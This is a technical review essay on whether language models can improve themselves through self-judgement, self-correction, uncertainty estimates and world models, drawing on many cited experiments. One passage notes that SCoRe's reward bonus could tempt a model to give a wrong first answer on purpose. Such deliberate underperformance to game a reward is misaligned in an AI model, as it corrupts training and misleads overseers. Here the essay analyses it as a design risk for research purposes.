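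The top of that range overstates the loss from self-judgement, because the 53.3% run had two stages of training and the 40.7% run had one. Self-judgement trailed true labels by 5.9 points after one stage (40.7% against 46.6%) and by 8.5 after two (44.8% against 53.3%). The model also reached 53.3% when it used its own verdicts in the first stage and true labels only in the second, so self-judgement was an adequate substitute in the first stage but not in the second.

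The 12B model came within a point of the true-label result. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger models can judge and revise their own work well enough to reduce the need for true solutions. That may be right, but a single stage of true labels added only 6.1 points for this model, so it needed only a small gain to come close. Size also can't be the whole explanation, because the 7B Qwen model gained only 2.1 of a possible 13.3 points, while the smaller 4B Gemma model gained 11.2 of 15.6.

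The 1B model improved only with the strictest of four thresholds for accepting a verdict, and got worse with the other three. Its judgement was close to guesswork. In a test on 50 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, it accepted 16 of the correct ones and 15 of the incorrect ones. The 4B model accepted 26 correct and 21 incorrect solutions, a small difference but enough to start learning from. After one round of training, it accepted 31 correct and 9 incorrect. Its judgement had improved along with its ability to solve problems, without any true labels, which counts against the idea that a model's judgement is fixed.

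Even so, three rounds of training barely changed the share of puzzles the 4B model solved at least once in 32 attempts, which was 78.0% before training and 78.8% after.

The gains were smaller outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained models on 20,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning questions that includes proofs and other problems that can't be checked automatically. The 4B Gemma model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but slipped from 89.2% to 89.0% on grade-school arithmetic. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 2.5 points on MATH-500 and lost half a point on Knights and Knaves. Doubling Gemma's training examples brought little further improvement and lowered its scores on two of the tests. Qi and colleagues suspect that the models couldn't tell flawed but plausible reasoning from sound reasoning, but they couldn't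 confirm this because the training questions had no answer key.

### Gains from uninformative rewards

A model trained on its own verdicts may gain a few points even if those verdicts contain no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained models with rewards unrelated to correctness, including random ones, and some Qwen models still improved. Wilson and colleagues, who ran all their training on a Qwen model, acknowledge this as a limitation.

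Partly wrong labels are easy to explain. If each verdict has an independent probability ε of being reversed, the expected change to the weights is

(1 − 2ε) × the change from true labels.

With 30% of verdicts reversed, training still moves the model in the right direction, at 40% of the strength it would have with no reversals. At 50% the formula gives zero. In line with this, Wilson and colleagues found that the change produced by a purely random reward had no consistent relation to the change produced by true labels. A model that improves under random rewards must therefore be benefiting from something else. Training might be bringing out a habit the model already had, or the test problems might have appeared in its pretraining data.

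Learning the expected answer format can also look like learning to reason. Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues tested for this by rewarding Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only for putting its answer in the right format:

| Test | Before training | Format reward | Majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit multiplication | 79.1% | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| Linear equations | 44.0% | 55.3% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain in multiplication depended on the vote, but on linear equations the format reward alone produced about 70% of the gain. Both trained columns somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers reported the best test score from each run.

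The early gains in Shafayat and colleagues' runs are harder to interpret for the same reason, since they also used a Qwen model. The Knights and Knaves study is less vulnerable to this problem because it included Gemma models, and because the 1B model serves as a rough control: its verdicts were close to chance and its score barely moved. A random-reward run on each model would have tested for the problem more directly.

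### Training the judge

If judgement is the bottleneck, researchers can train it. Wu and Raghunathan did this by having a reviewer imitate a copy of itself that could see a reference solution. Fine-tuning the reviewer on the informed copy's finished reviews brought no improvement, and rewarding it only for correct verdicts helped slightly. The method that worked let the reviewer write its own review and shifted its probabilities at each token towards those of the informed copy.

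With this reviewer, the 8B solver outperformed much larger models working without one. It scored 21.0% on the hardest science questions, compared with 8.0% for a model with 235 billion parameters. The comparison favors the smaller model, which had up to 20 rounds of revision.

Wu and Raghunathan then used the reviewer to train a solver that RLVR could no longer improve. The solver attempted a problem, revised its solution after each review, and earned a reward if its final answer matched the key. Its first attempts, made before it saw any review, also improved, from 10.7% to 14.7% correct on the hardest mathematics problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on an easier set. The same amount of additional RLVR without reviews produced no gain.

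The reference solutions turned out to be less important here than in training the reviewer. In another run the solver reviewed its own work, with no trained reviewer and no reference solutions:

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of review |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR only | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With the solver's own reviews | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the trained reviewer | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Most of the improvement in first attempts came from practice in using criticism, even when the criticism was the model's own. But the final reward depended on the answer key in every run, so none of these loops was closed. The model's judgement only guided its answers, and wrong answers earned no reward. In majority-vote training, the model's judgement also determines the reward, so a mistake goes unpenalised if most attempts share it.

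## Self-reflection and the filtering of hallucinations

A model can also review an answer before anyone sees it, with no change to its weights. If writer and reviewer share errors, as the second premise holds, this should help only up to a point. Researchers can easily test this by asking for an answer, then a review, and counting how many answers got better and how many got worse.

### Reviewing with and without new information

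Self-correction covers two different procedures. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises its answer after seeing only the question and that answer. In the other kind, it also gets new information before revising, such as an error message, a search result or the output of a calculator. A message like "Your program crashed on line 12" is evidence that the program is wrong, which a prompt like "Are you sure?" doesn't provide.

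*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly distinguishes two behaviors in conversations: unsupported yielding, where a model gives up a right answer because the user objected without offering new information, and rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Both look like a change of mind, and, as the title indicates, training a model to resist objections can also make it worse at responding to evidence.

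Suppose a share p of the first answers are right, the review corrects a share c of the wrong ones, and it spoils a share d of the right ones. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pd.

If a model starts at 90% accuracy, a review that corrects 30% of its errors but spoils 5% of its right answers lowers its accuracy overall, because it gains 3 percentage points and loses 4.5. A more accurate model has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so its reviews have to be more careful.

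### The 2023 experiments

Several early papers reported large gains from self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that in some of them, the researchers had used the answer key to decide when to stop. They compared each of the model's answers with the key and asked for a revision only if it was wrong. The review could therefore never turn a right answer into a wrong one, so d was zero by design.

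This matters most for multiple-choice questions. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% after at most two rounds of revision with the help of the answer key. Each question has five options, so after one wrong answer, two different random guesses among the other four would include the right one half the time. Guessing at random in the revisions would therefore have raised the score to about 88%.

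Huang and colleagues then removed the answer key. They asked each model a question, had it review its answer, and asked the question again with the review included in the prompt.

| Model and test | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Key decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
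| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama 2, grade-school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

The GPT-4 and Llama 2 rows are based on 200 questions each, so GPT-4's two-point loss on CommonsenseQA is a difference of only four questions. Llama 2's drop is far too large to be due to chance.

One question was about Terry, who eats two yogurts a day, sold at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that he spends $75 on them in 30 days, but when it was then prompted to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake in the calculation. A more neutral prompt, asking GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, lowered its mathematics score only from 91.5% to 91.0%. None of the wordings tested produced a gain.

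They also found two unfair comparisons in earlier work. Having several copies of a model debate an answer had looked useful, but when both methods used nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on grade-school mathematics and a majority vote scored 88.2%. In a writing task, the review prompt had clearly asked the model to include all the required words, but the first prompt hadn't. When the first prompt included the full instruction, initial drafts covered 81.8% of the words, and reviewing lowered that to 75.1%.

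These models are several generations old, and none had the reinforcement learning that later reasoning models received. The result may not hold for current models, but the same controls are still useful for testing newer claims.

### Which answers improve on review

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* concluded that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the survey found no successful self-correction from prompting alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

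Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, looked for such tasks. One was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. As with Sudoku, a solution is much easier to check than to find. At the other extreme were multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. Their counts give these rates of correction and damage:

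| Model | SAT: errors corrected | SAT: right answers spoiled | Exam: errors corrected | Exam: right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 6% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 0% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 1% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 1% | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on the exam) | 100% | 0% | 16% | 27% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% on SAT without outside help, so models can correct their own reasoning in at least some cases.

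The exam scores also rose, but the gain is less impressive because Haiku started at 11%, below the 20% expected from blind guessing among five options. From a start that low, changing answers at random would tend to raise the score. Haiku abandoned about three-quarters of its right answers and still gained 2.5 points, because it had so many more wrong answers to change.

Stav and colleagues also had two other language models rate how easy answers were to check in each part of BBEH, a benchmark of varied reasoning tasks. Reviewing tended to help more on the parts rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This fits the generation-verification gap from the training experiments.

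Results were worse in materials science. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models without extended reasoning reviewed their own answers, making 342 correct answers wrong and correcting 233 wrong ones. The loss was largest on easy questions, where the models had more correct answers to begin with. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had most often repeated it.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports more favourable rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three difficult tests. With CoVe, a method in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions, the model corrected 40.8% of its errors and changed 7.5% of its right answers to wrong ones. With RARR, which looks up evidence before revising, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%. By the formula, these rates mean that CoVe stops raising accuracy once about 84% of the first answers are right, and RARR once about 91% are.

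Part of any correction rate is luck. A model that gets a question right half the time will "correct" half of its errors on that question just by answering again. A proper test of self-reflection therefore compares it with a second attempt made without a review, or with a vote among several attempts.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin et al., 2026) compares self-correction with voting. Its method generates eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of criticism and revision, and then takes a vote. This beat a vote among eight unrevised solutions in most tests of four small models. On MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49.8% to 56.2% and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 29.4% to 58.0%.

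But each round takes three steps, so the method calls the model 104 times, compared with eight for the plain vote. The criticism also contributed little. When Bilal and colleagues had Qwen2.5-1.5B rewrite its solutions without criticism, it still scored 55.6%.

Counting revisions doesn't show much about whether they help, either. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods with high self-correction rates ended up with lower accuracy. Stav and colleagues saw an extreme case in the word game Codenames, where Haiku replaced about 99% of its clues when it reviewed them and its score fell.

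### Noticing an error and repairing it

A failed review can mean that the model didn't detect the error or that it detected the error but couldn't fix it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) separates these cases with probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. The probes could reliably detect when a model was likely to have made an arithmetic error. When the researchers had the model redo the flagged steps, it corrected at most 11.8% of the real errors but left every correct step intact.

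Models sometimes know how to correct an error but fail to do so in their own text. *Cross-Context Review* describes an experiment by Tsui (2026) in which 14 open models without reasoning training failed to fix errors in their own output but fixed identical errors when a user supplied them. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. *Cross-Context Review* therefore proposes reviewing work in a fresh session, so that the model reads its answer as if someone else had written it. This can't help with errors that the model would also accept in someone else's work.

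Stronger models may gain less from reviewing their own answers. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper suggests that a strong model already avoids the easy errors, so those that remain are deeper. This is plausible for some tasks, but the strongest model in the SAT test corrected all of its errors.

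Wu and Raghunathan measured how much a model's criticism helps when the true answers are used to identify which solutions are wrong. In one run, the model was told only that its solution appeared to be incorrect. In another, it also got an untrained reviewer's comments, which added 5.2 points on hard mathematics problems. So the same kind of criticism that does harm when a model reviews everything can be useful once a reliable check has picked out the wrong answers. Huang and colleagues' runs with the answer key also had such a check.

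### Training a model to correct itself

A model that reviews its own answers badly may be able to learn to review them well. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on revisions that had turned wrong answers into right ones. The model mostly learned to leave its answers unchanged, and the little correcting it learned worked better on mistakes from before the fine-tuning than on those it made afterward.

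Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning in two stages. In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer and a penalty if its first answers drift away from those it used to give. This stops it from merging the two attempts into one. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, r₁ and r₂, with a bonus of

α(r₂ − r₁),

where α is a constant, ideally above 1. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns the bonus, and spoiling a right answer costs the same amount. Without a bonus, the model can do equally well by giving its best answer first and never changing it.

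| On MATH-500 | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all the problems. Reviewing its answers used to lower the model's accuracy by 11.2 points and now raises it by 4.4, almost entirely because the model stopped changing right answers to wrong ones, rather than because it corrects more errors.

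When Kumar and colleagues trained the model in the ordinary way, on single attempts with no review, its first answers reached 61.8%, which is 2.6 points below SCoRe's second answers. Reviewing helped more in programming, where accuracy on HumanEval rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

When α is above 1, the bonus could encourage a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose, because a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α, while two right answers earn only 2. First answers on MATH-500 improved, so this can't have happened much there.

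SCoRe used an answer key throughout training but doesn't need one when it answers a question. The same is true of CURE, a coding method described in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). One model writes both programs and unit tests, and the system runs every program against every test. The rewards favour tests that distinguish good programs from bad ones. After training, the model can check its work by running tests it writes itself. The results give it new information about what the program does, but not about whether the tests are right.

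Imitation has also failed in other experiments. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to catch and fix them. The models barely improved, and they often repeated their own errors even after catching them, partly because artificial errors differ from the ones models actually make.

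It can't be the whole explanation. In a small pilot, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) used errors the models had made themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol marked each error and wrote a repair instruction, and a checker confirmed that the resulting corrections led to right answers. The trained models became better at predicting the text of a correction, but when continuing from an error on their own, they did worse than models without this extra training.

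### Reasoning models that backtrack

RLVR helps explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero began to recheck its steps. The model gets more reward if it tends to catch real mistakes and less if it tends to doubt correct steps.

Models have some ability to correct their own reasoning before any training in self-correction. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted errors in the middle of models' reasoning and let the models continue. All the models sometimes recovered, including ones with no advertised training in self-correction. On MATH-500, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B recovered about as well as QwQ, an early reasoning model. The errors meaningfully reduced the accuracy of every model except DeepSeek-R1.

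*AhaPro* (Guo, Qin et al., 2026) studied backtracking in eleven recent models on 400 rebus puzzles, in which the shape and position of words or pictures represent a phrase. It compared the first and last answers in each visible chain of reasoning.

| Model | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.9% | 0.0% | 11.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.5% | 5.4% | 4.7 points |
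| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.0% | 4.1% | 0.6 points |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8% | 5.3% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 22.8% | 5.9% | 8.4 points |

All eleven models were more accurate in their last answers than in their first, so backtracking helped on balance. Still, even Qwen 3.8 Max, the best at correcting, fixed fewer than a quarter of its initial errors. These figures cover only traces with a readable first and last answer, and visible reasoning may not match what happens inside the model.

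When models noticed a conflict between their answer and the clues, they made no effective revision in 33% to 67% of traces, depending on the model. They also dropped between 8% and 60% of the better interpretations they found. Removing the earlier reasoning made models less likely to keep a wrong answer, but only slightly more likely to find the right one.

### Facts the model never learned

A model can find something it missed by rereading its answer to a puzzle, because the puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. Rereading won't reveal an obscure person's date of birth if the date was never in the training data or the model didn't retain it. Nothing in the weights or the question determines the date, so the model's answer remains a guess however many times it checks.

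Reviewing a factual answer has more modest uses. It may recover a fact that the model can identify as correct but failed to produce, as in Davidson and colleagues' experiments. It may also reveal a contradiction, such as a scientist publishing a book before she was born. Its most general use is to estimate the model's uncertainty, so that the system can add a warning to a doubtful answer or replace it with "I don't know".

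### Semantic entropy

One way to estimate uncertainty is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Counting identical strings won't work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning instead. Two answers belong together if a language model judges that each implies the other. The semantic entropy is then

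H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the answers' probability in group i. If ten sampled answers count equally, it works out like this:

| Ten answers to a question about a date | Semantic entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different dates | 3.32 bits | flagged |
| Seven give one date and three another | 0.88 bits | depends on the threshold |
| Ten give the right date in different words | 0 | passes |
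| Ten give the same wrong date | 0 | passes |

Semantic entropy needs no answer key, and it works for the errors it was designed to catch, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so another attempt would probably produce a different one. Across their tests, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with about 69% for entropy calculated from the wording alone.

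The last row of the table shows a limit that more samples can't remove. A model that has learned a popular myth will repeat it every time, and the filter will treat it like any well-known fact. Majority voting has the same weakness, and training on the vote would also reinforce the error, which filtering doesn't do. The filter can also flag correct answers as hallucinations, since a prompt like "Name a river in France" has many right answers with different meanings.

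### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model would state a date it doesn't know. One part of the argument covers pretraining, and the other covers what comes after it.

A model that wrote only valid statements could also be used to test whether a statement is valid, since it would give invalid ones almost no probability. So if the training data isn't enough for a model to tell valid statements from invalid ones, a model that matches the data well must sometimes write invalid ones. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so seeing a million of them doesn't help a model predict the next one. If the training data mentions 20% of people's birthdays only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

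This holds for a base model that is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things are true, but not for every system. A program that looked up questions in a small database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p on average and abstaining earns nothing, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues propose announcing a confidence threshold t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The expected score for answering is then

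p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to abstain.

On this account, hallucination results partly from incentives. A model can avoid many false statements without learning new facts if it can roughly estimate its own uncertainty and is rewarded for declining to answer when unsure. This doesn't prevent confident errors, because a model that is 95% sure of a myth will answer under almost any confidence threshold.

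### Abstention and search in practice

OpenAI illustrated the trade-off in 2025 with two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web search. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put the older model ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered. Both models are now old, so these error rates are weak evidence about current systems, but any benchmark that scores only accuracy distorts rankings in the same way.

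Long answers need a finer method, because one biography may contain thirty claims of varying reliability. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained a model to split its answer into separate claims and give each a confidence. Their method is also called CURE but has no connection with the coding one. It has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples, in which another model has adjusted the confidence levels to match evidence retrieved for each claim.
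2. It learns to prefer versions of an answer that make the same claims with better-matched confidence.
3. Reinforcement learning then rewards accurate claims. The confidence figures are excluded from this step, because a model that could adjust both would simply become confident about everything.

In the last stage, each true claim adds 0.4 to the reward and each false one subtracts 0.6. Making a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 60% likely to be true, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with that threshold. When the model answers a question, the system can also drop any claim whose confidence is below a chosen level.

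The share of true claims rose from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact, a set of questions requiring long factual answers, and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Confidence estimates improved less consistently, and on biographies the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy grew from 0.12 to 0.19. Much of the progress therefore came from more accurate claims, and less from better confidence estimates. As with SCoRe, the training signal came from outside the model, here from retrieved evidence.

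Search can supply the missing fact. GPT-4o answered about 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, and in March 2025 OpenAI reported 90% for a version that could search the web. SimpleQA is a favourable test for search because people wrote its questions around facts they had found online. Looking things up made less difference for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The model corrected 51.3% of its errors with RARR, which uses search, and 52.1% with CoVe, which relies on the model's own knowledge.

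### How much of the claim survives

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) still repeats the strong form of the claim, citing Huang and colleagues as having shown that current models can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. That was a fair summary of 2023 models, but it doesn't fit the SAT results or the net gains from backtracking on rebus puzzles.

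Without new information, a model can correct an error only if the question and its existing knowledge are enough to reveal the error. Reviewing its answers helps overall only if it can also recognise when it was right the first time. Reinforcement learning can improve that judgement, but in SCoRe and both versions of CURE the training depended on an outside check. For facts the model never learned, self-reflection can at best lead it to say "I don't know", and it may not do even that for false beliefs the model holds consistently.

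## Grounding and world models as sources of correction

A system that never learned someone's date of birth can look it up instead of guessing. This is an example of grounding, the correction of a model by something its own outputs don't determine. The third premise of the argument against closed loops also allows for correction by an accurate world model, such as the one AlphaZero had in the rules of the game. If language models have already learned a similar world model from text, or can train inside one, they might need much less contact with the outside world.

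### Three meanings of "world model"

Researchers use the term for three different things:

- An internal representation is a pattern in a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) that matches some state of the world, such as the position of the pieces in a game.
- A learned simulator is a network trained to predict the next state from the current state and an action, written p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). An agent can try out actions in it.
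- An explicit model is a set of rules that a person can read and change, such as the rules of chess, the equation for gravity or a diagram of causes and effects.

AlphaZero used an explicit model, which MuZero replaced with a simulator learned from play. An internal representation is a weaker source of correction than either, because a network may track the state of a game without being able to predict the result of a different move, and it may not use that state when it produces an answer.

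### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence for internal representations comes from the board game Othello. A newly placed disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another disc of the player's own colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what is on each square. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) explains that the model learned from 20 million game transcripts, without being told the rules or even that there was a board.

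Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the board from the model's activations. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that these probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for probes trained on an untrained network. A powerful probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the model, so an intervention provides stronger evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board. Othello-GPT therefore uses its internal board to choose moves.

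Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of a probe's success could come from the move list alone. The comparison uses a floor, which is the accuracy of a predictor that knows who placed each disc but never works out the flips, and a ceiling of perfect accuracy. A probe's share of the possible improvement is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A linear probe that labels each square black, white or empty is 74% accurate, below the floor of 80%. With the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty", accuracy is 99% against a floor of 81%, which is 92% of the possible improvement (calculated before rounding). So the model does keep track of flips, but from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. Yuan and Søgaard found similar board features in seven language models trained on the game.

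Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, whereas ordinary text describes a much messier world. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places. Garg found that fragments of the place names alone explain 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide, but the published probes explain most of the rest. For places within New York City, the probes do little or no better than the names.

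Language models can also keep track of where objects are in a story. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested this with short narratives in which people move objects from place to place. Human readers picked an object's final location correctly 79.3% of the time. The accuracy of Pythia models rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. Performance held up when the objects had made-up names, so the models weren't just guessing where such things usually belong. But the readers had only 40 seconds for each story, and the stories involved no changes other than movement.

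### Maps that fail after a detour

A model can pass ordinary tests even if its internal map is badly flawed. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of intersections, and a probe of its internal state could usually identify its current location.

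Legal moves are weak evidence, however. A version of Connect Four could have seven columns and 1,000 rows, with players dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, would choose a legal move more than 99% of the time.

The researchers therefore used a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be legal after both. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test. The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by another model's directions and found nonexistent flyovers and streets with impossible orientations. Occasional random errors can't explain this, because adding them to correct directions at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

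They then introduced detours by replacing some of each model's turns with random legal ones. The table shows how often the complete route was still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest under varied traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Training on random walks exposed the model to many more situations that an efficient driver would avoid. This model also had about three times as many training routes as the varied-traffic model, but the two were the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them. Similarly, an Othello model trained on randomly generated games coped with unexpected moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. A self-improvement loop that keeps only successful attempts may therefore remove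 the variety that a good world model needs.

General-purpose language models had a similar weakness. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that Vafa, Chen and colleagues gave it when the clues fixed a single arrangement. But when different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which clues could follow, and scored only 0.21 for consistency. GPT-4 is old, but the result shows that a system can answer correctly without a coherent model of the problem.

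### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Kepler could predict the orbits of planets, and Newton later found the law that explains them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer would take the same step. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion until its predictions were almost perfect, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which should follow

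F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers searched for a formula that matched the model's predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

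In Othello, models fine-tuned to output the board often got squares wrong, but the boards they produced still had the right set of legal moves. This doesn't contradict the probe results, because a network can represent the whole board and still rely on something cruder when it learns a new task from a few examples.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with gravity to the model's design in *From Kepler to Newton*. The earlier model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so it had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. They made three changes:

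1. They gave the model continuous coordinates, so that nearby positions had similar values.
2. They added noise to the positions it saw in training, which made it less sensitive to its own small errors.
3. They let it see only the most recent positions instead of the whole orbit.

The first two changes produced a model that fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. With the third, its activations represented Newtonian forces. Transformers can therefore learn the law, but accurate prediction alone didn't lead them to it. The third change also builds in part of the answer, because under Newton's laws the last two positions determine the next one. Researchers studying an unknown law wouldn't know which restriction to impose, and would need new experiments to choose between models that predict equally well.

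### Learning inside a simulator

An agent with a learned simulator can practise without acting in the real environment. Dreamer 3, an agent designed to do this, alternates between playing a game, training a simulator on the results and practising in the simulator. Each return to the game provides new evidence of where the simulator's predictions were wrong. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that Dreamer 3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data, which it did within 100 million steps of play.

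Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, never plays the real game during training. It learns in three phases:

1. A network learns to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions.
2. The same network learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict the rewards for tasks such as mining a block.
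3. The agent practises in the simulator. Each imagined sequence starts from a recorded situation, the simulator generates what follows, and the learned reward model scores it.

In the third phase, the agent compares what happened with what it expected. It calculates the value of step t as

R_t = r_t + γ[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_{t+1}],

where r_t is the predicted reward, v_t is the agent's estimate of future reward, and λ sets how far it relies on the imagined sequence rather than on that estimate. The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of an immediate one. The estimate v_t lets a short imagined sequence teach the agent about rewards far beyond its end.

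Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions, although it succeeded in fewer than 1% of its attempts. The recordings were 2,500 hours of people playing the game, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview. Dreamer 3 needed no human play because it could act in the game, but both simulators learned from what actually happened there.

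### Simulated environments for language-model agents

Language-model agents also practise in artificial environments, such as working copies of websites and SSR's sealed containers. An agent learning to process refunds might click through a copy of an online shop, and a program would then check the shop's database. Ordinary software determines what each click does, so the agent can't make a refund appear just by claiming to have issued it. The copy is less reliable about anything the software doesn't determine, such as how an angry customer would reply.

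Developers sometimes use another language model to fill this gap. ZeroSearch, a 2025 system from Alibaba, trained search agents without a search engine by having a language model write the search results. It made more of the results misleading as training went on. With a 14-billion-parameter model writing the results, the agents did better than those trained with a real search engine. But ZeroSearch rewarded the agents by comparing their final answers with an answer key, so the correction came from the key rather than from the simulated pages they practised on.

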